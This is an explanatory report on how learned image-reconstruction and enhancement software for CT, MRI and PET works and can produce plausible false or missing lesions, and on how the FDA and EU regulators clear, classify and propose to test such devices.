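# Approval, validation and monitoring of learned image-reconstruction software in radiology and pathology

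## What learned image reconstruction does and how it can go wrong

Learned image reconstruction uses a model trained on earlier images to turn a medical scanner's raw measurements into a picture. Image enhancement, a related technique, changes an existing picture, for example by removing noise or sharpening edges. Both happen before a doctor sees the picture. Major manufacturers now offer scanners with learned reconstruction built in, according to *Artificial intelligence in imaging diagnosis of liver tumors*, and other companies sell enhancement software that runs on scanners of any make.

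Hospitals want this software because it can produce a clean-looking image from a lower X-ray dose, a shorter scan or a smaller injection. It does so partly by relying on what other patients' images looked like, which can erase a real finding or add a false one. The faulty image may look better than a faithful one. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medical device may be sold in the United States, therefore have to judge products that can produce convincing but inaccurate images.

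### How measurements become an image

CT, MRI and PET scanners collect signals that each mix information from many places in the body, and a computer reconstructs the image from those signals.

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the patient from a tube that circles the body, and a detector on the far side counts the photons that arrive along each ray. The number that left the tube is known, and the negative logarithm of the fraction that arrives gives the total absorption along the ray's path. Combining totals from many directions shows where the absorption took place, which a single total cannot do. *Efficient Computing for Medical Image Acquisition and Reconstruction* (Wang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2026) lists clinical scanners that take roughly 1,000 to 1,200 views of the patient, with about 800 to 1,000 detector channels in each row.

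In MRI, a strong magnet aligns the hydrogen nuclei in the body's water and fat, and a radio pulse tips them over. As they recover, they give off a signal that coils around the patient pick up. Extra magnetic fields that vary from place to place make the signal's frequency depend on position, so each reading measures how strongly one spatial frequency, a stripe pattern of a certain width and direction, is present in the whole image. These readings fill a grid called k-space. The centre of the grid holds the contrast and large shapes, and the outer parts hold the edges and fine detail. MRI is slow because filling the grid takes time.

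PET begins with an injection of a radioactive tracer, often a labelled sugar that tumours take up. Each decay leads to two photons that travel in nearly opposite directions. When two detectors in the ring around the patient register photons at almost the same time, the scanner records a decay somewhere on the line between them.

One equation covers all three machines:

y = Ax + noise

Here x is the unknown image, written as a list with one number for each small block of tissue (a voxel). The number stands for X-ray absorption in CT, the strength of the tissue's magnetic signal in MRI and tracer activity in PET. The list y holds the measurements. A is a table of weights for how much each voxel contributes to each reading, which depends on the scanner's geometry and the readings it takes. The noise comes mostly from counting a limited number of photons and from the electronics. Reconstruction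 means estimating x from y and A.

Image reconstruction is manageable when the data are plentiful and precise. A CT slice of 512 × 512 pixels has 262,144 unknowns, and a detector row of 900 channels that takes 1,000 views gathers 900,000 readings. Taking only one in eight of those views to reduce the patient's radiation dose leaves 112,500 readings, fewer than the unknowns. Many different images then fit the measurements equally well. They differ in the null space, the part of an image that does not affect the measurements. Noise adds to the problem because a small change in the readings can produce a large change in the image.

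The usual remedy is an assumption about what images look like. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), a study of learned methods for MRI and CT, gives the classical recipe: choose the image x that makes

(λ/2)‖Ax − y‖² + R(x)

as small as possible. The first term measures the mismatch between the readings that a candidate image would have produced and the readings that the scanner took. R(x) is a penalty on unlikely-looking images, such as speckled ones, and λ sets how much the measurements count against it. The penalty expresses the method's prior, meaning what it assumes about images before it sees this patient's data. Engineers used to write R by hand. Learned methods put in its place a network trained on thousands of earlier images.

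A reconstruction network can learn a great deal about anatomy in general, but it cannot add information about the particular patient, as *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) stresses. The paper's authors work at the FDA but do not speak for the agency. What the network has learned can still help a reader, because a smoother image may make visible something the data already contained.

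### The jobs that networks do

Some networks, such as Siemens's Deep Resolve and GE's AIR Recon DL for MRI, work on the raw measurements. Lyo, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, scanned 26 patients both conventionally and with Deep Resolve, producing 113 pairs of image series of the brain, spine and neighbouring regions. Mean scan time fell from 110.8 to 53.7 seconds because the scanner skipped more of k-space and repeated fewer measurements. Four readers slightly preferred the faster images, but they agreed poorly with one another and were asked only for preferences, not diagnoses. For diffusion-weighted MRI of the head and neck, *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Diffusion-weighted MRI Enables Shorter Examination Times* reports time savings of about 67% at 1.5 tesla and up to 55% at 3 tesla. Shorter scans matter most to children,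 the very ill and the claustrophobic, who struggle to lie still.

Denoising usually starts from a finished but grainy image. In CT, it allows a lower radiation dose. Ng (2026), in *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology*, reviewed 13 studies of commercial CT software in children and found dose reductions of 11.2% to 97.9%, with reductions of at least 50% in ten studies. Each study tested the software on 19 to 191 patients from a single centre, and the manufacturers disclosed little about how they had trained their networks.

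In PET, learned reconstruction allows less tracer or a shorter scan, but the product labels are misleading. Miwa, Yamao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Innovations in clinical PET image reconstruction* that most products sold as "deep learning reconstruction" for PET clean up an image that a conventional algorithm has already made. Of the five products they review, only United Imaging's HYPER DPR places its networks inside the reconstruction loop. A program that receives only the finished image cannot check its output against the patient's measurements.

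Canon's AiCE, one of those image cleaners, can produce images with false hot spots when the tracer dose is reduced. *18F-FDG dose reduction using deep learning-based PET reconstruction* (Akita, Takauchi and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups of 30 cancer patients, none of whom had a liver tumour. The two groups given less tracer had their images reconstructed with AiCE, and the standard-dose group had conventional reconstruction. The AiCE images had a better signal-to-noise ratio even at the lowest dose, but 16 of the 30 patients at that dose had two or more false hot spots in the liver, compared with none at the standard dose. In the middle-dose group, AiCE worked for most patients under 75 kg but failed in all five heavier ones. Akita and colleagues concluded that, for patients under 75 kg, the dose could be cut to 36% below the European guideline but no further. They suspect that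 Canon trained the network on few heavy patients, but the training data are not public. The groups contained different people, so differences between patients may explain some of the gap.

Super-resolution computes a finer image from a coarse one. Canon sells it for CT as PIQE. Such software may alter sharpness and noise texture as the dose changes, so Meier, Somasundaram and Brady (2026) tested PIQE at 12 dose levels in *Dose‑dependent image quality behavior of recently introduced clinical deep learning CT reconstruction*. Artifact removal tries to correct a known fault, such as the blurring and ghosting caused by patient movement during an MRI scan, and can avoid a repeat scan. A related use in PET corrects for photons that the body absorbs, without the extra CT scan normally needed.

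Image synthesis departs furthest from the measured data. Many MRI examinations need an injection of gadolinium, which brightens tumours but leaves deposits in the brain after repeated use and carries a rare, serious risk for people with failing kidneys. *Deep learning for contrast-enhanced MRI in pediatric brain imaging* separates three tasks: strengthening the effect of a normal dose, recovering the effect of a normal dose from a reduced one, and predicting the contrast image without an injection. *AI for image quality and patient safety in CT and MRI* describes a 2018 network that performs the second task, computing a full-dose brain image from a scan without contrast and one at 10% of the dose.

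In *Can AI Detect What Is Not Injected?*, Heidarikahkesh, Schreiter and colleagues (2026) tested breast MRI contrast images computed without a contrast injection. A separate detection program found 91% of 69 cancers on the real contrast images and 84% on the computed ones, including two it had missed on the real ones. The test was lenient, since any overlap with the tumour counted as a detection, and no radiologist was involved in detection. The pathology counterpart is virtual staining, which computes the look of a chemically stained tissue slide from an unstained or differently stained one.

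### Training, and what "generative" means

In supervised training, the developer shows a network pairs of images of the same patient, one poor and one good, and adjusts the network until its output is close to the good image. United Imaging trained its PET denoiser HYPER DLR on 313 such pairs, in which the poor image used half the scan time. Developers also decide how much different errors count. Miwa and colleagues report that when Canon trained AiCE, it gave tumours a weight of 10 and the background a weight of 1 so that the network would not smooth tumours away.

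Good images for training are not always available, because a full scan may take too long or expose a patient to too much radiation. Self-supervised training instead uses the imperfect data, checking a prediction made from one part against another part. Noise2Inverse, which *Enabling self-supervised learned primal dual with Noise2Inverse* (2026) applies to CT, splits a scan's readings into groups and trains the network to predict the image made from one group using the others. The groups share the same anatomy but not the same noise, so the network can reproduce only the anatomy. *Deep Learning‐Based Accelerated MR Cholangiopancreatography Without Fully‐Sampled Data* shows that networks for MRI of the bile ducts can also be trained without complete scans, though it defers the evaluation of diagnostic performance to later work.

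Unsupervised training uses no matched pairs. One variety needs only the scan being reconstructed. *Unsupervised Deep Learning for Inverse Problems in Computed Tomography* (2025) builds on a loop that starts from an almost blank image, computes the readings that image would give, compares them with the real ones, corrects the image and repeats. Another variety uses two unmatched sets of images, one with artifacts and one without, and trains the network until its output resembles the clean set. This is riskier because, if few patients in the clean set have tumours, an output without a tumour fits the set better than one with it. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (2025) identifies matching whole sets in this way as one source of false or missing structures.

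A model is generative if it learns what a class of images looks like well enough to produce new ones. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Heidarikahkesh and colleagues used a GAN for their breast images. To build a diffusion model, developers add noise to good images step by step and train a network to reverse each step. The network can then start from pure noise and produce a new, realistic image. For reconstruction, the software also pulls the image towards the patient's measurements as it removes the noise. Miwa and colleagues describe this technique as still at an early stage in PET.

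"Generative" and "unsupervised" are separate properties. For example, Liu, Sun and Liu (2025), in *UR‐cycleGAN*, used 13,210 matched image pairs from 37 patients to train a PET denoiser, although developers often choose that type of GAN for unmatched images. "Generative" is also a technical description, while US law sorts devices into three classes by how much control their risk calls for. Most radiological imaging devices are in the middle class, whatever kind of network they contain. The term doesn't identify which products are dangerous either, since Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, detected false structures even in the output of a conventional method with a hand-written prior.

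### What counts as a hallucination

When a CT scanner cannot measure from every angle, streaks run across the slice, but radiologists recognise them at once and know where they come from. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) compares such a slice with one that a super-resolution network computed from a version with a quarter of the resolution. The second slice looks clean, but it shows two loops of bowel and some plaque-like specks where the patient has one continuous loop and no such specks. The errors become apparent only by comparison with the reference image, which was made from complete data with a physics-based method.

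Granstedt and four other FDA scientists use that contrast to propose defining a hallucination as a plausible error. They call an error impactful if it makes the device perform worse at its task and benign if it has no significant effect. Obvious errors that a reader can trace to a known fault of the device are not hallucinations, however harmful. The streaks and the invented bowel loop are both impactful, but only the loop is a hallucination. The distinction matters because patients are usually protected from a bad image by a doctor who distrusts it, and a plausible error gives the doctor less reason to do so. A network could therefore make fewer harmful errors than the older method and still leave patients worse off. The definition is a proposal in a research paper, not an FDA rule.

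How plausible an error looks depends on the reader and the task. A false spot in the liver may be harmless on a scan ordered for the lungs but matter a year later, when someone consults the same scan about the liver. Even experienced readers differ. In the study by Akita and colleagues, two radiologists agreed perfectly on the number of false liver spots at the standard dose (a kappa of 1.00, where 0 is chance agreement), but this was easy because only one patient in that group had a false spot. At the lowest dose, with AiCE, their kappa was 0.556.

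*DREAM*, a position paper on nuclear medicine (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2025), uses "hallucination" only for realistic but false abnormalities that AI adds, and classifies an erased lesion as a general error. Kc and colleagues count removals as well as additions. The wider definition is better for judging safety, because under the narrow one a network that deleted tumours and added nothing would have a hallucination rate of zero.

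Under the FDA scientists' definition, an error can count as a hallucination even if the network did not cause it. Delfino and colleagues inserted a simulated lesion into a real brain MRI and reconstructed the image twice, once conventionally and once with a network. With a quarter of the data, both images showed the lesion. With an eighth, neither did. The conventional image was then so poor that a radiologist would probably have discounted it, while the network's image looked fit for diagnosis. By the definition, the network's image contains an impactful hallucination and the conventional one is merely an obvious failure. But an eighth of the data may have held too little information about the lesion, in which case an engineer might find no fault in the network to repair. The classification is still a reasonable guide to patient risk, because the poor image would prompt a second scan and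 the convincing one a clean report. The definition can also exclude serious errors. Granstedt and colleagues imagine a network that must draw half of a patient's organ from a scan of the other half. The result might be wildly wrong and still not a hallucination, because any expert would see that it was nonsense.

The spots in the liver raise a harder problem because the reference image can be wrong too. In one woman weighing 87.6 kg, Akita and colleagues found a spot on the AiCE image that also appeared on their reference, a conventional image from a longer scan. Neither CT nor MRI showed a lesion, so they counted the spot as false. The FDA scientists' definition doesn't require a neural network, so the spot on the conventional image also qualifies as a plausible error. A developer who checked the AiCE image only against that reference would have accepted the spot as real.

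## How a device reaches the market in the United States

A manufacturer needs FDA permission to sell reconstruction or enhancement software for diagnosis in the United States. For most of this software, FDA reviewers decide whether the new product is as safe and effective as one already on sale. They seldom require evidence that doctors reach the right diagnosis from its images.

### Regulations, predicates and clearance

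The evidence a manufacturer needs depends first on the device's class. Most radiological imaging devices are in class II, which usually requires only 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. For clearance, the manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. A device in class III, the riskiest, normally needs premarket approval, for which the manufacturer has to show, usually with clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective in its own right.

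The manufacturer first finds the federal regulation that describes its type of device. For CT scanners this is 21 CFR 892.1750, which also covers their components and accessories, so a reconstruction network built into a CT scanner is reviewed as part of a scanner. MRI and PET scanners have similar regulations, 892.1000 and 892.1200. An independent company's program that denoises finished images usually falls under 892.2050, for medical image management and processing systems, which also covers programs that outline organs or measure tumours. All four types are in class II. The regulation affects the choice of predicate, so of two networks that do similar work on a CT image, one may be compared with a whole scanner and the other with image-processing software.

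The predicate must have the same intended use as the new device. Under the Act, the two may use different technology if data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and if the technology raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) applies this rule to AI, so a device that uses AI can be substantially equivalent to one that does not. For example, a network trained on thousands of patients can reach the market by comparison with a scanner that uses a fixed formula.

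A critic could argue that such a network raises a different question of safety, because its errors can pass for real anatomy, as the false loop of bowel did. The FDA has in effect taken the opposite view by clearing these products through the 510(k) route.

A network that the FDA has cleared can serve as the predicate for the next one. The second manufacturer then compares its product with the first network and does not have to compare it with the conventional scanner. If each new product were slightly worse at showing small lesions, the losses could add up without any single comparison revealing them.

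If a low- or moderate-risk device has no suitable predicate, its manufacturer can ask the FDA to create a new device type through De Novo classification. Later products can then use that device as their predicate. The FDA "clears" 510(k) devices, "grants" De Novo requests and "approves" class III devices, and "authorised" covers all three.

### Indications that name no disease

A manufacturer's performance data must support the device's indications for use. Many imaging devices have very general indications. Delfino and colleagues quote one for a device that produces several kinds of image "of the structures and/or functions of the entire body". Because such an indication is a claim about producing images, the FDA looks for physical laboratory tests and overall judgements of image quality. In its guidance on MRI, nuclear medicine, ultrasound and solid-state X-ray devices, the FDA also asks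 for sample clinical images to show that the system can produce images fit for diagnosis. Manufacturers with general indications usually submit no results for particular diagnostic tasks.

A hospital can use the same reconstruction software on scans for liver metastases, strokes and broken bones, although the manufacturer may have tested it for none of them. Delfino and colleagues warn against assuming that the FDA has evaluated every application of such a device, or that its images suit every clinical task.

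One reason given for the FDA's approach is consistency. The agency tries to ask for similar evidence from products of the same type while allowing for new technology. Without that policy, the maker of a new network would have to meet a standard that its predicate never met. But laboratory tests and sample images became the standard when reconstruction methods mostly failed in visible ways, and they may not be enough for methods whose errors look plausible.

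The second reason is practical. Congress has told the FDA to request the least burdensome evidence that will answer its question. A study of one diagnostic task needs suitable patients, several readers and a reliable way to establish who has the disease, and a whole-body scanner is used for a great many tasks. A good result for one task may not carry over to another. These are strong reasons not to test every task, but they do not rule out testing the few in which a missed finding would do the most harm.

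The last reason is that measurements of image quality can sometimes replace clinical tests. This is the weakest of the three, as a study described by Delfino and colleagues shows. Three readers looked for liver metastases on CT. They gave low-dose images reconstructed with a network a mean quality score of 3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for conventional images at the standard dose. The signal-to-noise ratio in the metastases was also better with the network. Yet the readers found 159 of the 161 metastases on the conventional images and only 136 on the network's images. The study changed both the dose and the reconstruction method, so it cannot show which caused the loss. However, hospitals buy this software largely to reduce the dose, so the combined effect is what matters to patients. Delfino and colleagues say that the field still needs measurements reliable enough to replace task-specific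 tests.

If a manufacturer submits evidence that its device is safe and effective for a specific task, such as finding liver lesions, the FDA can add the task to the device's indications and the manufacturer can advertise it. But a general indication is cheaper to support, and radiologists can still use the images to look for liver lesions. Manufacturers therefore have little reason to run the more informative study unless they expect the specific claim to win customers.

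### The petition to exempt image analysers

Harrison.ai, an Australian radiology firm, petitioned the FDA to exempt certain computer-aided detection devices from premarket review (Radiology Business, *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*). The company called the existing routes to market "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI". The American College of Radiology, which represents US radiologists, urged the agency to put patient safety first. The FDA took comments on the petition until 27 February 2026.

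The petition concerned only software that analyses existing images. A detection program, for example, marks a suspicious spot on a scan but leaves the scan unchanged, so a radiologist can look at the spot and disagree. Exempting a reconstruction network would be harder to justify because it produces the scan, and a radiologist could not see a tumour that the network had erased.

### The 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

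The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 describes what manufacturers should put in an application for any device that uses AI. In FDA guidance, whether draft or final, "should" means that something is suggested but not required, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the statute and regulations.

The FDA asks the manufacturer to state that the device uses AI, explain what the AI does and list the compatible scanners and scanning protocols. The manufacturer should also describe who will use the device, how it fits into clinical work and how much it automates. A risk assessment should cover the risk that users misunderstand the device or lack information about it. That risk would apply to a denoiser, because its output looks like an ordinary scan.

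Under the labelling recommendations, the label should give the source of the training data, the hospitals that supplied them, the number of cases, the demographic mix and the method for establishing the correct answer. It should give similar details for the test data, along with the main measures of success and the performance criteria that the manufacturer set in advance. Performance figures should have confidence intervals and be broken down by important subgroups, such as age, sex and severity of illness, and by site and equipment. The manufacturer should also disclose known limitations, including the scarcity of some kinds of patient in the training data.

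Such a label could have helped the PET departments that use Canon's AiCE. Akita and colleagues could only guess that AiCE's failures in heavier patients came from training on few people of that size. The FDA's examples of subgroups do not include body weight, but manufacturers can report subgroups beyond those examples.

The FDA suggests summarising this information in an optional model card, a short standard description of a model, its purpose, its users and the evidence behind it. The draft includes a blank example and a completed one within a sample 510(k) summary, the public document that gives the basis for a clearance.

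The recommendations on performance suit image restorers less well. The FDA's examples of performance measures include sensitivity, specificity and the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well a test separates people with a disease from people without it. These measures require a yes-or-no answer or a score, but a denoiser produces only an image, so its manufacturer could calculate them only by having a person or a detection algorithm make decisions from the images.

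The FDA also insists on the meaning of "validation" in its quality regulations, which is objective evidence that a device can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use. AI developers often use the word for tuning a model during development. If software is intended simply to produce images of the body, its manufacturer could meet the FDA's definition without testing any diagnosis made from those images. More careful paperwork alone would therefore not close the gap that general indications leave.

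The FDA's draft guidance received 46 comments, according to *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*, published by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. Two trade associations of device manufacturers, AdvaMed and MDMA, asked for a comprehensive revision, and MDMA wanted the agency to publish a second draft for comment before finishing the document.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative devices

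On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It has even less legal force than a draft guidance. The FDA states on its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that it is not proposing any change of policy, and it leaves open whether the ideas fit within its existing legal powers. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA began its work on AI devices in general with a discussion paper in 2019 and published the main guidance years later. In the meantime, policy took shape through decisions on individual products.

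Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes a definition of generative AI as a class of models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to generate "derived synthetic content", including images, video, audio and text. A diffusion model that reconstructs a scan starting from random noise easily fits this definition. A developer could reasonably argue either way about a denoiser trained on matched pairs of images. It also outputs a computed picture that resembles its training images, but engineers would not usually call it generative.

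#### The risk grid

The FDA proposes to judge the risk of a generative function on a grid with two axes. One axis describes what the function does, in four steps:

- giving information without directing anyone to act, such as a cardiovascular risk score
- directing an action, such as urging someone to seek emergency care
- taking an action under a clinician's supervision
- acting with full autonomy

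The other axis is how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, lists the agency's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting insulin ranks high. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a doctor ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

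The activity axis would understate the risk of an image restorer, placing it at the lowest step because it recommends nothing. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains the logic of the axis: as a device becomes more autonomous, people oversee it less, and a wrong output becomes more likely to cause harm. Advice in words is usually easier to question when it is less directive. For example, a doctor can check a risk score against the patient's records. But a radiologist looking at a restored scan usually has no other version to check it against, and so has little oversight of the software. The FDA may rank devices for patients as more serious because patients cannot check the output, and the same reasoning could apply to a radiologist who has only the processed image.

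#### Testing competence

Reviewers have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. The FDA argues that chatbots need new tests because they can receive any question and give any answer. The agency therefore draws on how medicine examines doctors, who qualify without being tested on every case they might meet. The manufacturer would first run benchmarks, which are standard tests without patients, on the finished device, and then confirm the results in conditions closer to clinical care. The amount of testing would depend on the device's place on the grid.

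Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarks could cover. Most of them, as compared below, suit a conversational device for patients or doctors.

| Benchmark element | What the FDA would test | Nearest equivalent for an image restorer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Sending patients to urgent care when necessary, and only then | None |
| Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulative prompts | Rejecting scans from unsupported scanners, doses or body parts |
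| Calibration and uncertainty | False confidence about contested or outdated information | Marking areas that the measurements support poorly |
| Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients | Preserving the lesions that a reader has to find |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, jumping to conclusions | None |
| Quantitative analysis | Drug doses, unit conversions, implausible values | Correct lesion sizes, tissue densities and tracer uptake |
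| Communication | Clear language, empathy, users' over-reliance | Telling the reader that a network processed the image |
| Robustness | The same answer to repeated or reworded questions | The same anatomy on repeated scans or repeated runs |
| Subgroup performance | Demographic groups, dialects, literacy | Body size, age, disease and scanner model |
| Agentic skills | Planning, use of tools, human checkpoints | None |

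The FDA would choose elements to suit each device, so it would not test image-reconstruction software for empathy. The elements that matter most for images would need new tests, and the list has no element for the main danger, which is that a picture shows something the patient does not have or omits something they do. Robustness is the most directly useful element. Some diffusion models produce a different picture each time they run on the same measurements, and a lesion that appears in only some of the pictures is a warning that the measurements do not establish whether it is real.

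The proposed methods of clinical confirmation fit reconstruction software better. Innolitics describes five, in order of increasing rigour: evaluation on past patients' data, shadow deployment, encounters with actors who play patients, review of real cases by clinicians and prospective studies. All but the encounters with actors are useful for reconstruction software. A manufacturer could run stored scanner measurements through a new network and compare the results with known diagnoses. In shadow deployment, the device runs in a hospital but staff do not use its output for care, so a department could collect restored images alongside its ordinary ones at no risk to patients. Many of these studies need the raw measurements, which hospitals do not always keep, or a fuller reference scan, which they do not always make.

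The comparison with doctors' exams suits image restorers in one respect, because a whole-body scanner, like a chatbot, has too many uses for anyone to test them all. An exam could instead cover a few chosen tasks, such as finding small liver lesions or early strokes. The FDA is also considering whether independent bodies could run benchmarks and maintain the test data, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A shared set of raw scans with known lesions would let hospitals compare products, which they can't do from general claims about image quality.

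#### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it could "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device if the manufacturer monitored it more closely after it went on sale. The manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of outputs, or watch for drift.

Innolitics strongly supports this exchange. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model in one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also says that the cost of studies before sale can bankrupt companies. The firm gets its income from such companies and has promoted the idea since 2024, but its point about unpredicted failures is persuasive, because even a careful trial may include few patients who are very heavy or have unusual implants.

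The exchange is weaker for image restorers because monitoring works only if someone notices the errors. A doctor reviewing a chatbot's transcript can read its bad advice, but a reviewer who sees a clean liver on a restored scan cannot tell whether the software removed a tumour unless the hospital also has the unprocessed data, another scan or a later diagnosis. Repeating the benchmarks would reveal a change in the software but not an error that was there from the start. Until hospitals can routinely collect the data needed to check restored images, the exchange would give up evidence that manufacturers can produce in return for monitoring data that may never be collected.

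Lenz, a device regulation specialist, is also doubtful, for a different reason. The FDA has already said in guidance on other devices that data collected after sale may fill some gaps in the evidence, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept such data in place of evidence from before sale.

### Replies to the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and much of the disagreement among them concerns who should bear responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be accountable for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. This argument is especially strong for reconstruction software, because the manufacturer knows the training data and can test the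 network against complete scans, while a radiologist sees one finished image.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using the risk grid to plan evidence and manage risk, but opposes letting it become a second classification system alongside the legal classes. It also asks for worked examples, because the line between informing and directing is unclear, and warns that sharp boundaries would tempt manufacturers to design products around them. Covington's lawyers note that the FDA has not explained how positions on the grid correspond to classes I to III, or how much evidence each position would require.

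The Chamber also rejects the term "competency", which it thinks suggests human-like general ability. It wants tests of the specific tasks that a device should perform safely in its intended use. This would improve the evidence for devices with specific stated tasks. But the only stated task of a scanner with a general indication is to produce images, so the Chamber's approach would leave the evidence for it much as it is now.

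Lenz thinks the new vocabulary adds little, because benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that manufacturers already carry out. Lenz sees an earlier problem in deciding what a device with varying outputs should achieve, since a test can't have a pass mark without a standard. This is less difficult for image restorers, because a phantom's contents are known and a patient either had a tumour or did not.

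After an FDA advisory meeting on generative AI in November 2024, AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its review routes (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). Some lawyers now question whether the FDA has authority over devices that perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. This dispute largely does not affect image-restoration software, because the law does not reserve making scans for doctors.

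### Whether the FDA has authorised a generative device

Official and commercial accounts conflict on whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device. After the discussion paper appeared, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that was generative. In June 2026 UpDoc, whose software follows up patients between medical visits, announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software with large language models that patients use directly, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Innolitics gives the clearance number as K253281 and the date as 23 December 2025.

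The FDA did clear UpDoc's product, so the conflict is probably about what counts as a generative device. According to Innolitics, the product's language model talks to the patient, but fixed rules govern the medical decisions. An official who classified devices by the part that makes the medical decisions could leave UpDoc out, while the company counts any device that contains a language model. The spokesperson's remark is too broad if it means that no cleared product contains a generative model, but it may be correct if it means that the FDA has not yet let such a model make the medical decision.

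The FDA has given breakthrough designation to several other generative products, including tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. The designation gives companies closer contact with the agency during development but does not permit them to sell the product. Limbic, which provides therapy through an AI voice agent, is taking part in an FDA pilot that lets firms collect evidence from products in use before authorisation.

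None of this shows whether a cleared reconstruction or enhancement product contains a generative network. The disputed examples are products that communicate with patients or interpret images, whereas scanner software is reviewed as part of a scanner or an image processor. According to Innolitics, the FDA states in the discussion paper that it regulates medical devices and not generative AI as such. A manufacturer could therefore seek ordinary 510(k) clearance for a CT scanner that uses a diffusion model, but it would have to persuade the reviewers that the model raised no different questions of safety and effectiveness from those raised by its predicate.

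## How devices reach the market in Europe, the United Kingdom and Asia

In the European Union, the manufacturer of reconstruction software works out its product's risk class, collects the evidence and, unless the product is in the lowest class, hires a notified body to check the work. Notified bodies are mostly private companies. National authorities appoint and supervise them, but no government agency decides whether most reconstruction software may go on sale. If the notified body issues a certificate, the manufacturer adds a CE mark and may sell the product in every member state.

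In the EU, a manufacturer has to show that its device meets the requirements of the 2017 Medical Device Regulation, whereas a 510(k) applicant in the United States has to show that its device is equivalent to one already on sale. The EU added the AI Act in 2024, but its main requirements for medical devices do not yet apply.

### Classifying the software in the European Union

The device regulation has four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. A product's class depends on its intended purpose, meaning what the manufacturer claims it does, not on how the software works, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026). A neural network and a fixed formula sold for the same purpose therefore fall into the same class. The manufacturer chooses the class, though national authorities can challenge this. If several rules apply, the product takes the highest resulting class,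 according to DocMCP's *MDCG 2021-24*.

Three provisions matter most for image software:

- Rule 10 puts equipment that emits ionising radiation for diagnosis in class IIb, along with devices that control it or directly influence its performance. MRI scanners, which emit no ionising radiation, are in class IIa.
- Rule 11 covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The starting point is class IIa. The class rises to IIb if a decision could lead to serious harm or surgery, and to III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm.
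- Software that drives a device, or influences its use, takes that device's class.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states, publishes guidance on applying these rules. Its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), revised in June 2025, is not legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the regulation authoritatively.

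A reconstruction network built into a CT scanner is the easiest kind to classify. It has no purpose separate from the scanner's, so it shares the scanner's class, which is IIb because the scanner emits X-rays.

A stand-alone MRI denoiser that takes finished images from a hospital's archive has its own purpose. Doctors use its images for diagnosis, so Rule 11 puts it in at least class IIa. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, interpreted an early draft of the MDCG's guidance as ending class I for medical software. If the manufacturer also sells the denoiser as a way to run shorter scans, it arguably influences the use of the scanner. According to RAPS, the guidance classifies software separately if it has its own purpose and also drives hardware, but never in a lower class than the hardware. This does not raise the denoiser's minimum class, because the MRI scanner is also in class IIa.

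Artifact-removal software sold to hospitals could fall into class IIa or class IIb, even if the underlying network is the same. A program that corrects streaks from metal implants in finished CT slices from any scanner does not control a scanner, so a manufacturer could reasonably place it in class IIa under Rule 11. If the program runs on the scanner's raw measurements, or the manufacturer advertises it as allowing a lower dose, a notified body could argue that it influences how staff use the scanner and belongs in class IIb.

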